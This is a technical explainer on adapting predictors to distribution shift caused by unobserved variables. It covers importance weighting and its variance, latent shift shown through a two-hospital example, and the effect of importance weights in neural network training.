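# Adapting predictors to new environments when variables are unobserved: importance weighting, marginalisation and invariant risk minimisation

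## Distribution shift and unobserved variables

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to examples with known answers, then applies it to new cases without them. The usual guarantees hold only if both sets of cases follow the same probability distribution. Often they don't, as when a hospital adopts a risk score that a vendor developed on other hospitals' patients, or an agency takes a model fitted in one state and uses it in another. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift (or dataset shift) and the attempt to correct for it domain adaptation. One predictor affected by distribution shift is the sepsis risk score from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. Hundreds of US hospitals use the score, but *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites an evaluation in which it did "substantially worse" in the field than Epic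 had claimed.

Many such failures come from an unrecorded variable. People label photographs much the same way everywhere, so with images mostly the inputs change. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), in tabular data such as census records the relation between the inputs and the answer often changes too, because some relevant variables are missing from the table.

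### Source, target and risk

A predictor estimates a label Y from inputs X. An environment, or domain, is a setting, such as a hospital, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. The source environment has distribution p and supplies labelled training data. The target environment, where the predictor will be used, has distribution q and usually supplies inputs without labels.

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the prediction f(x) against the true label y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there, so in the target

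R_q(f) = E_q[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ],

which under the 0–1 loss is just the probability of an error. Computing a risk exactly would take the whole distribution. Training therefore minimises the average loss on the n examples at hand,

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

and this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM on the source comes close to the best possible source predictor, which under the 0–1 loss picks whichever label is likelier under p(y | x). The distribution q appears nowhere in the procedure. Whether the result is any good in the target depends on how the two environments are related.

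### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the standard definitions of distribution shift differ in which factor they hold fixed. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) trace the shifts to an unobserved variable U whose distribution differs between environments. The kind of shift depends on which variables U influences, shown in a causal graph by arrows from causes to effects.

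Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. In the graph U → X → Y, the hidden variable U changes the distribution of the inputs, and the probability of each label depends only on the inputs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give credit-card fraud as a case where X determines Y, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

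Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same, and its graph is U → Y → X. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. The predictor still needs correcting, because p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x) changes with p(y). For example, a patient with a cough is more likely to have influenza during an epidemic.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates it with American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where p(x) stays the same. The graph X → Y ← U produces this narrower kind of shift, because U affects the label but not the inputs. Reddy and colleagues use the term for any change in p(y | x), which suits hidden variables better because they usually affect the inputs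 too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the size of the change in p(y | x) is not well defined at inputs that never occur in the source, because the source distribution leaves p(y | x) arbitrary there.

(The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one under which p(y | x) *does* change, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

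Latent shift arises when U confounds X and Y. The graph has arrows U → X and U → Y, and usually a direct link between X and Y. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) defines latent shift as a change in the distribution of U, p(u) ≠ q(u), while everything conditional on U stays fixed, so that p(x, y | u) = q(x, y | u). In the graphs of *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a square node stands for the choice of environment. For latent shift, the square would have a single arrow, into U.

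A change in the distribution of an unobserved variable U can change p(x), p(y), p(x | y) and p(y | x) together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, calling them rare and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Latent shift belongs to that class, but it is more tractable than the class as a whole because all the changes have one cause and much stays fixed given U. Because U is unobserved, however, nobody can verify from X and Y alone that those parts stay fixed.

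U does not have to be a group of people. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) imagine several drone manufacturers, where X is the design (battery mass, wing chord), Y is the flight speed and hovering time, and U is the quality of manufacture.

### How a hidden variable changes p(y | x)

Suppose U takes finitely many values. The probability of y given x is the sum of the joint probabilities of y and each value of U, and the chain rule splits each term in two:

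p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y, u | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x).

Summing out a variable in this way is called marginalising over it. So what looks like a single relation between X and Y is an average of the relations within the groups, and the weights are the shares of the groups among cases with input x. Bayes' rule gives those shares:

p(u | x) = p(x | u) p(u) / p(x).

Under latent shift, p(y | x, u) and p(x | u) carry over to the target, while p(u) does not. The target therefore averages the same within-group relations with different weights, and subtracting gives

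q(y | x) − p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) [ q(u | x) − p(u | x) ].

If p(y | x, u) is the same for every group u that can produce x, it factors out of the sum. The bracketed differences then add up to zero, so p(y | x) does not change. This happens when U gives no further information about Y once X is known, as in the graph U → X → Y. Covariate shift is guaranteed to hold under every change in p(u) only in this case.

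With two groups the converse is easy to see, because the difference becomes a product:

[ p(y | x, U=1) − p(y | x, U=0) ] × [ q(U=1 | x) − p(U=1 | x) ].

The left factor is non-zero if the groups differ. The right factor depends on the odds of group 1 given x, which are the overall odds of group 1 times the ratio p(x | U=1) / p(x | U=0). This ratio is the same in both environments, so any change in the overall odds changes the odds given x by the same factor, unless x rules out one of the groups. With three or more groups, a shift can leave p(y | x) unchanged. For example, if the groups have label rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at some x, moving from equal thirds to an even split between the two extreme groups leaves the average at 0.5. A change in p(u) therefore generally changes p(y | x), but not always.

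Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that wrongly assuming covariate shift and reusing the source model produces an error equal to the square of the same difference. More data does not reduce this error. They state that it is non-zero whenever p(x) and p(u) both change, which is slightly too strong because cancellations can make it zero, though only by coincidence.

### Two hospitals

A small invented example makes the size of the effect concrete. X = 1 means that a patient tests positive on a screening test, Y = 1 that the patient has the disease, and U is membership in one of two patient groups that neither hospital records. Group 1 is 10% of patients at the source hospital and 90% at the target. Everything within the groups is the same at both:

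- P(X=1 | U=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | U=0) = 0.2
- P(Y=1 | X=1, U=1) = 0.2 and P(Y=1 | X=1, U=0) = 0.9

In group 1, then, positive tests are common and mostly false alarms. In group 0 they are uncommon and mostly right. At the source hospital,

p(X=1) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

p(Y=1 | X=1) = (0.08 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.9) / 0.26 ≈ 0.68

and at the target hospital,

q(X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

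q(Y=1 | X=1) = (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9) / 0.74 ≈ 0.22.

| | Source hospital | Target hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients in group 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Share of patients who test positive | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Share of group 1 among positive tests | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Disease rate among positive tests | 0.68 | 0.22 |

ERM on the source data learns to diagnose the disease after a positive test. This policy is right at the source, where it gives false alarms for about 8% of all patients. At the target it gives false alarms for about 58%, and the opposite policy would be better. Within each group, however, a test result means the same thing at both hospitals. A predictor that took both X and U as inputs would therefore face only covariate shift, and the rates 0.2 and 0.9 would still be correct at both hospitals.

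Cai and colleagues ran much the same experiment on real data. They trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving educational attainment out of the inputs. Marylanders tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so it serves as U. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained, still on West Virginia only, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of that gain may not come from correcting for the shift, since education improves prediction in either state. But they also compared the original model's errors at inputs that are common in both states, and attributed a substantial part of the original drop in accuracy to a change in Y given X.

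Pooling data from several environments does not by itself correct for an unobserved variable. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within every environment, but the average of a hidden variable U differs across environments. A linear regression of Y on X alone, fitted to the pooled data, has a negative slope. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and here ERM gets the sign of the relationship wrong even in its training environments.

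### Why adaptation needs an assumption

Suppose the target hospital sends test results but no diagnoses, and 74% of its patients test positive. This is consistent with the latent shift above, under which 22% of the positives have the disease. It is equally consistent with a covariate shift in which positive tests have become more frequent but 68% of the positives still have the disease. The source records and target inputs are identical in both cases. More test results would make the 74% estimate more precise, but would not help determine whether 22% or 68% of the positives have the disease.

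Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example of distribution shift in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. Any classifier's error rates before and after the flip add up to one, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which labelling applies. Adapting a classifier therefore requires an assumption from outside the data about how the target labels relate to the source labels.

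Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation without target labels. They considered two further assumptions, that the source and target inputs have similar distributions and that some classifier in the class under consideration does well in both environments. If only one of these holds alongside covariate shift, no algorithm that lacks target labels is guaranteed to succeed.

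*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats an example from earlier work. For a small step ξ, the source inputs are the odd multiples of ξ between 0 and 1, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples, all with label 1. The available classifiers are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything below some cut-off. The two sets of inputs interleave so finely that they look nearly alike, and each set has a threshold that makes no mistakes on it. Yet the best threshold for the source gets at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the target wrong. Covariate shift holds only vacuously, because no input occurs in both environments.

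The covariate shift assumption needs overlap to have any content, meaning that whatever can occur in the target can also occur in the source. But even under very strong assumptions, Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of examples needed for adaptation can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which usually cost much less than labelled ones.

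### Three responses and the data they need

Importance weighting reweights the source examples to match the target's input distribution. It weights each example by the ratio of its input's probability in the target to its probability in the source. This suffices if p(y | x) is the same in both environments and every input that occurs in the target can also occur in the source (overlap). The method needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, the least demanding data requirement of the three methods, but a confounder breaks the assumption that p(y | x) is the same.

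Another approach is to account for the hidden variable U, either by reconstructing the groups or by averaging over them without identifying them. This approach assumes that the distribution of the other variables given U stays fixed. X and Y alone seldom reveal enough about U, so these methods need extra variables, most importantly a proxy, which is a recorded variable that carries noisy information about U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest using the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income. Their method needs the extra variables only in the source data, along with unlabelled inputs from the target. Rahiminasab and colleagues instead use labelled data with proxies from several sources, and sometimes proxies from the target as well.

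The remaining response is to predict only from relationships that are the same in every environment seen so far. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known method of this type. It needs no target data, but it does need labelled data from more than one environment and a record of which environment each example came from. The environments also have to differ enough from one another, a condition central to the theory in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026). Two source hospitals with the same mix of patient groups would not help, because every relationship, including the misleading one between the test and the disease, would look stable across them.

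## Importance weighting under covariate shift

Importance weighting works without target labels because, under covariate shift, source labels and target inputs together determine the target risk. Written as a sum over inputs and labels (an integral, if they are continuous), that risk is

R_q(f) = Σ_{x,y} q(x) q(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y).

Covariate shift means that q(y | x) = p(y | x), so the source can supply this factor. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then turns the sum into an average over the source:

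R_q(f) = Σ_{x,y} p(x) p(y | x) · [ q(x) / p(x) ] · ℓ(f(x), y) = E_p[ w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

The importance weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x) is 2 for an input twice as common in the target as in the source, and 0.5 for one half as common. Weighted training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

instead of the ordinary average loss. For any fixed predictor, the expected value of this quantity is the target risk. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced the method for models trained by maximum likelihood.

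Covariate shift often comes from selection. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the example of credit scoring, where a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved but wants predictions for everyone who applies. If approval depended only on the recorded inputs x, the right weight is proportional to 1 / P(approved | x). Approved applicants from a group with a one-in-five approval rate then count five times as much as those from a group the lender always approves. But if loan officers also used unrecorded information that predicts repayment, approved and rejected applicants with the same x would repay at different rates, and the importance-weighting identity would not hold.

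### When overlap fails

The derivation divides by p(x), so p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is. Suppose 30% of the target hospital's patients are children, but the source hospital treats only adults. No weighting of the source records can represent the children, so the weighted source risk includes losses only for the adult 70% of the target, and the model's predictions for children depend entirely on how it extrapolates from adults.

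In principle, the average weight can reveal a lack of overlap. With overlap, the weights average E_p[w] = Σ_x p(x) q(x) / p(x) = 1, while in the example they average 0.7. In practice, most estimation methods force the average to 1, which hides the problem. Looking for target inputs with no similar source records is safer.

Overlap can also hold formally but be of little practical use. Any two Gaussian distributions overlap, but if their means are far apart, almost no source records fall where the target has most of its probability.

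### Estimating the weights

The analyst has only samples from p(x) and q(x), so the weights q(x)/p(x) must be estimated. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, by Huang, Smola and colleagues, argues against estimating the two densities and dividing, because a small error in p(x) can produce a very large weight and because estimating two whole distributions is more work than the task requires. Most later methods estimate the ratio directly.

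One of them needs only an ordinary classifier. Pool the source and target inputs, mark each with its origin, and train a classifier to predict the origin from x. Bayes' rule converts its output into a weight:

w(x) = [ P(source) / P(target) ] × [ P(target | x) / P(source | x) ].

If the pool has equal numbers of records from the two hospitals, 74% of its positive tests come from the target, so w(1) = 0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.85. For negative tests, the weight is 0.26 / 0.74 ≈ 0.35. Bickel and colleagues train this classifier together with the final predictor, because fixing the weights first does not generally give the best combination of classifier and predictor.

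Kernel mean matching, the proposal of Huang and colleagues, looks for weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample. It maps each input x to a vector of features φ(x) and chooses weights β_i for the n source inputs x_i to minimise the distance to the m target inputs x′_j:

‖ (1/n) Σ_i β_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j φ(x′_j) ‖²,

with every β_i between 0 and a cap B, and their average close to 1. If φ(x) were just x, this would match the average inputs and nothing more. The method instead uses a kernel, a function that computes inner products in a much richer feature space. For suitable kernels the mean vector determines the whole distribution, and with unlimited data the solution is exactly q(x) / p(x).

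Kernel mean matching returns weights only at the source points rather than a function of x, so its settings are hard to choose by cross-validation. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) addressed this in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* with the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). KLIEP models the weight function ŵ(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs. It maximises Σ_j log ŵ(x′_j), which makes ŵ large where target inputs lie, while keeping the average of ŵ over the source inputs at 1. This amounts to making the reweighted source ŵ(x) p(x) as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Because ŵ is a function, it can be evaluated at held-out target inputs to compare different bump widths.

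Squared error works too. Expanding E_p[(ŵ − w)²] gives E_p[ŵ²] − 2 E_p[ŵ w] plus a constant, and E_p[ŵ w] equals E_q[ŵ]. The unknown ratio has dropped out, leaving

½ E_p[ŵ(X)²] − E_q[ŵ(X)],

which two sample averages can estimate. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimise this quantity. In the simpler of their two versions, the solution requires only a system of linear equations. They report accuracy comparable to the best existing method at a lower computing cost. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, later placed the existing estimators in a single framework, where they differ in how they measure the distance between ŵ and w.

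*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes an alternative with no tuning parameters. The method assigns each target input's share of the total weight to the nearest source input. It can be computed even when the source and target samples occupy different regions, but its guarantees still assume overlap.

The early experiments were encouraging. Huang and colleagues compared kernel mean matching with unweighted training and with weights based on the true sampling probabilities. Their method was the most accurate of the three in 13 of 23 experiments and beat unweighted training in all of them. However, they had created the shifts themselves by choosing training examples with a known bias. Where that bias depended only on the inputs, covariate shift held by construction. (In some experiments it depended on the label instead, and the method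 helped there too.)

### When weights help

Correct weights do not always improve a predictor. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument that they are unnecessary when the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter setting θ* gives the true p(y | x). At each x, θ* maximises the expected log-likelihood, and any other θ falls short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the model's. Because θ* is best at every x, it is also best on average under any distribution of x. Unweighted maximum likelihood therefore converges to the right answer for both source and target.

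A misspecified model cannot be right everywhere, so reducing its errors at some inputs can increase them at others. Shimodaira's example, which Huang and colleagues reran, fits a straight line to data from the curve y = −x + x³, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Source inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. Under a Gaussian input distribution, the slope of the best line is the curve's average slope, −1 + 3E[X²], which is +0.5 for the source and −0.73 for the target. Unweighted training on source data therefore produces a rising line, although the curve mostly falls over the target inputs.

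With unlimited data, the rising line has a mean squared error of about 0.29 in the target, compared with 0.09 for the falling line that weighted fitting would give. Nearly all of that 0.09 is noise. The falling line is much worse in the source, where it adds about 0.51 to the squared error. The weights move the model's errors to inputs that are rare in the target, without making the model better at representing the curve. A cubic model would not need weights.

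For a long time the theory covered mainly simple parametric models, and later work on flexible ones mostly assumed that the model class contained the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, dropped this assumption for kernel ridge regression, which can be linear or very flexible depending on the kernel. They proved that the predictor converges to the best approximation of the true function within its class, with "best" defined by the training weights. If the class contains the true function, the predictor converges to it under any weighting. If not, only the importance weights give the best approximation for the target distribution, even for nonparametric models, for instance when a class of smooth functions has to approximate a jump.

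A model flexible enough to contain the true function could remove the need for weights in the final fit, but Sugiyama and colleagues point out that very complex models have a large variance, so in practice one wants a model that is only as complex as necessary. Choosing that model by cross-validation on source data would still require weights, because the held-out errors are source errors. In Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009), kernel mean matching gave its largest and most consistent gains when the model was simpler than the data suggested, which fits the theory. In deep networks, which are at the other extreme of complexity, the effect of the weights can fade during training.

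### The cost in variance

Unequal weights make an average less precise. If the losses have equal variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)², whereas n equally weighted losses would give σ²/n. The weighted sample is therefore worth

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

ordinary records. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* describes this effective sample size as the number of subjects, each with weight 1, that would give the same accuracy. Since the weights average 1, it is close to n / E_p[w²] in a large sample, or 1 / E_p[w²] per record.

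For the two hospitals,

E_p[w²] = 0.26 × 2.85² + 0.74 × 0.35² ≈ 2.20,

so 1,000 source records are worth about 455. That is a tolerable price, but it multiplies with the number of inputs. If a Gaussian input keeps its variance while its mean shifts by δ standard deviations, E_p[w²] = exp(δ²). A shift of 0.5 in one input leaves 1,000 records worth about 779. With the same shift in each of 20 independent inputs, E_p[w²] is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the 1,000 records are worth about 7. No single input has moved far, and a plot of any one of them would show two heavily overlapping bell curves.

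The same quantity appears in the guarantees for weighted training. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that if no weight exceeds M, the target risk of a fixed predictor is, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now the chance of failure), at most its weighted average loss plus

2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_p[w²] log(1/δ) / n ).

The second term dominates for large n and depends on the sample size only through n / E_p[w²]. When the weights are unbounded but E_p[w²] is finite, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee, but it tightens more slowly, at roughly n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

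E_p[w²] can also be infinite. Take a source N(0, 1) and a target N(0, s²) with the same mean but a different spread. For s² below 2,

E_p[w²] = 1 / ( s √(2 − s²) ),

and from s² = 2 upwards it is infinite. At s² = 1.5, 1,000 records are worth 866, at s² = 1.9 they are worth 436, and at s² = 1.99 only 141. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives the general rule for s² > 1, which is that the average of w^α is finite only for α below s² / (s² − 1). A wider target is the dangerous case because the weight grows without limit in the tails, where the source has few records. When the target is narrower than the source and the two have the same mean, the weights never exceed 1/s.

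Cortes and colleagues tested how this affects learning. They labelled two-dimensional points as positive inside a circle and negative outside, and trained a linear classifier using the true importance weights. The source and target were each a mixture of two Gaussians, with one centre shared and the other different. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just above the threshold of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. They attribute such failures to a few extreme points. If the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target 10, the most extreme of n source points has a weight of order n^0.99, so a single point can carry about as much weight as all the others together.

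The effective sample size computed from a sample may not reveal this, because it is finite by definition and looks adequate as long as the sample contains none of the rare records with enormous weights.

### Reducing the variance

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted risk estimate into bias and random fluctuation. The bias, E_p[(w − ŵ) ℓ], comes from using weights ŵ that differ from the true weights w, and it does not shrink as the labelled sample grows. Large weights increase the random fluctuation. Most remedies accept some bias to reduce this fluctuation.

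Clipping replaces w(x) with min(w(x), c) for some threshold c. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that a well-chosen threshold can speed up convergence, even when the true weights are known. In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues, however, clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse, because those weights were correct and the target depended on them. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to help more when large weights are estimation errors. Learning in their experiment did speed up when they sorted the records by weight, divided them into groups, and gave each record the average weight of its group.

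Shimodaira introduced exponentiated weights, w(x)^λ with λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives full weighting. In the hospital example, λ = 0.5 changes the weights to 1.69 and 0.59 and raises the effective sample size from 455 to about 770. The analyst still has to choose λ. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead average predictors fitted with several degrees of weighting. When the model is misspecified, their average does as well in large samples as the best combination of the candidates. When the model is correct and the penalty is suitable, the average moves back towards ordinary least squares. Both results match what theory recommends, and the analyst does not need to know in advance which case applies.

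Another 2026 result concerns ratios that are both unbounded and unknown, a combination that earlier theory mostly avoided. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the relative ratio

φ(x) = q(x) / [ α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x) ],

which compares the target with a mixture of target and source and can never exceed 1/α. They then truncate the estimate and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ), raising the truncation limit as the sample grows. The resulting predictor learns at a near-optimal rate over a range of conditions, and that range widens the faster the unlabelled sample grows relative to the labelled one. But the proof requires the average of w^k to be finite for some k above 2. In the Gaussian example this again means s² < 2, so the method makes unbounded weights estimable without extending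 the range of shifts that weighting can handle.

Computing weights from fewer inputs can be better. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) considers a summary R(x) that keeps everything in x relevant to the label, and weights each record by the ratio of the summary's probability in the new environment to its probability in the training environment. Each of these weights is the average of the original weights over inputs with the same summary, which reduces variance. If only two of the 20 shifted Gaussian inputs affect the label, weights based on those two give 1,000 records an effective sample size of about 607 instead of 7. However, it is hard to know which inputs can be dropped, and dropping one that affects the label makes it an unobserved variable.

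Such measures do not always make weighting worthwhile. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) tested weighting on students' mathematics scores, with the target scores available for checking. The robustness checks included trimming extreme weights and leaving out two variables that predicted a student's population but not their score. The added variance still outweighed the reduction in bias, particularly with flexible models, which have the least bias to remove.

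### What weighting cannot correct

All of this assumed that p(y | x) is stable. In the two-hospital example it is not, because the hidden group U affects both the test result and the disease. The weights themselves are exactly right there, 2.85 for positive tests and 0.35 for negative ones. But every patient with a positive test has the same weight, so it cancels from the estimated disease rate:

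(2.85 × number of positives with the disease) / (2.85 × number of positives) ≈ 0.68.

The true rate at the target hospital is 0.22. Any weight that depends only on x cancels in this way, so weighting does not change the prediction of a model that is free to fit each x separately.

The weighted estimate of the risk is also wrong. If every positive test led to a diagnosis, the estimated share of target patients with a false alarm would be 0.74 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 23%, but the true share is 58%. The effective sample size of 455 does not reveal this error. Weights of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for group 1 and 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for group 0 would recover the correct rate of disease among patients who test positive, 0.22, but neither hospital records the groups.

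In terms of the importance weight, the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues for the squared error under latent shift is

( p(y | x) − q(y | x) )² = ( Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x) [ 1 − (q(u) / p(u)) / w(x) ] )².

The bracket compares two ratios, the change in how common group u is and the change in how common input x is. Covariate-shift correction sees only the second. For a positive test the brackets are 1 − 9 / 2.85 ≈ −2.16 for group 1 and 1 − 0.11 / 2.85 ≈ 0.96 for group 0. The sum is

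0.2 × 0.31 × (−2.16) + 0.9 × 0.69 × 0.96 ≈ 0.47,

which is the gap between 0.68 and 0.22 up to rounding.

The terms cancel under ordinary covariate shift, when p(y | x, u) is the same for every group. The error is also zero at any input x that occurs in only one group, because w(x) then equals q(u) / p(u) for that group and the bracket is zero. Error can therefore arise only at inputs that several groups share.

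Assuming label shift instead does not generally help. The label shift correction multiplies p(y | x) by [q(y) / p(y)] / w(x), which uses one ratio per label, but the true correction requires one per group.

Some evidence suggests that the covariate-shift assumption can fail on real data. Enabe and Provasi found one case where their guarantee for weighted predictors failed, and it failed more often when the label distribution changed more. They attribute this to the covariate-shift assumption rather than to the guarantee. *Beyond reweighting* cites a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences in results between sites. Reweighting on those characteristics could have removed only that small part of the differences, although the study measured programme effects rather than prediction error.

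## Importance weighting in neural networks

Importance weights determine where a model makes its errors if it cannot fit every training example. Large networks can usually fit them all, so a classifier may end up with no training errors. Whether the weights still affect its predictions on new inputs then depends on the training procedure, mainly the loss function and when training stops.

### The maximum-margin argument

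A binary classifier can compute a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. An example's margin m is its score if the label is positive and minus its score if the label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every example a positive margin. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and its multi-class version, cross-entropy, approach zero as margins grow but never reach it. Once a linear classifier separates the data, doubling all its parameters lowers the loss without moving the boundary between the classes. Gradient descent therefore increases the magnitude of the parameters indefinitely.

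Two points are enough to show what this does to the weights. Let x = −1 be a negative example with weight 1 and x = +1 a positive example with weight 9. The score is ax + b, so the boundary lies at −b/a. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), which makes the total loss

9 e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−(a−b)).

Starting from a = b = 0 and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives

a + b = log(1 + 18t) and a − b = log(1 + 2t),

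where t is the number of steps times the step size. The extra weight gives the positive example a lead in margin that approaches log 9 ≈ 2.2 and then stops growing, while both margins increase without limit. The boundary is at −0.46 when t = 1, at −0.17 when t = 100 and at −0.10 when t = 10,000. It converges to 0, the midpoint, where unweighted training would have put it from the start. A weight of 900 would lead to the same place, only later.

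The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a fixed length. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, briefly explain why weights cannot affect it. A weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of the same point, and copying a point does not change which points lie closest to the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for weighted training of linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear networks under further separability conditions.

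### Experiments with class weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018) made the observation that prompted this proof in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 17 weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. These are weights for label shift, but the maximum-margin argument applies to any positive weights. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), there was no clear relation between the two.

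The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while networks with the same importance weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. Still, even extreme weights seem to have affected the labels little more than the random start did.

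Cats and dogs may be distinct enough for the correct labels to be the same under any weighting, in which case the weights should make no difference. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels. With that much noise, an ideal weighted classifier would give every image the heavier class's label once the ratio of the weights exceeded 95:5, or 19:1. The networks fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights still had no meaningful effect.

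Discarding examples from one class, by contrast, changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo the change. This fits the argument, because discarding examples can remove the points that determine the boundary, while giving them positive weights keeps every point in the training set.

The effect can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so the importance weights may still affect the predictions when training stops.

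Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, found the same pattern in a small replication on cats and dogs, with only three random starts per setting. The differences between weightings disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also tested covariate shift by merging cats and dogs into "animals" and cars and trucks into "vehicles", then changing the mix within each class. All the models, including one trained without any shift, scored about 50.3%. This is chance level on what should be an easy task, so the test gives no information about weighting.

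### Early stopping and regularisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the importance weights lose their effect. Another is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so prevents the margins from growing indefinitely. Adding a penalty λ(a² + b²) to the two-point example leaves the final boundary at −0.31 for λ = 0.1, at −0.21 for λ = 0.01 and at −0.15 for λ = 0.001.

The same weight of 9 thus has three different effects, depending on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target distribution. Byrd and Lipton's main objection to the remedy is that nobody has a principled way to choose a penalty or stopping time that gives a weight its intended effect. In practice, one would choose by weighted accuracy on held-out source data.

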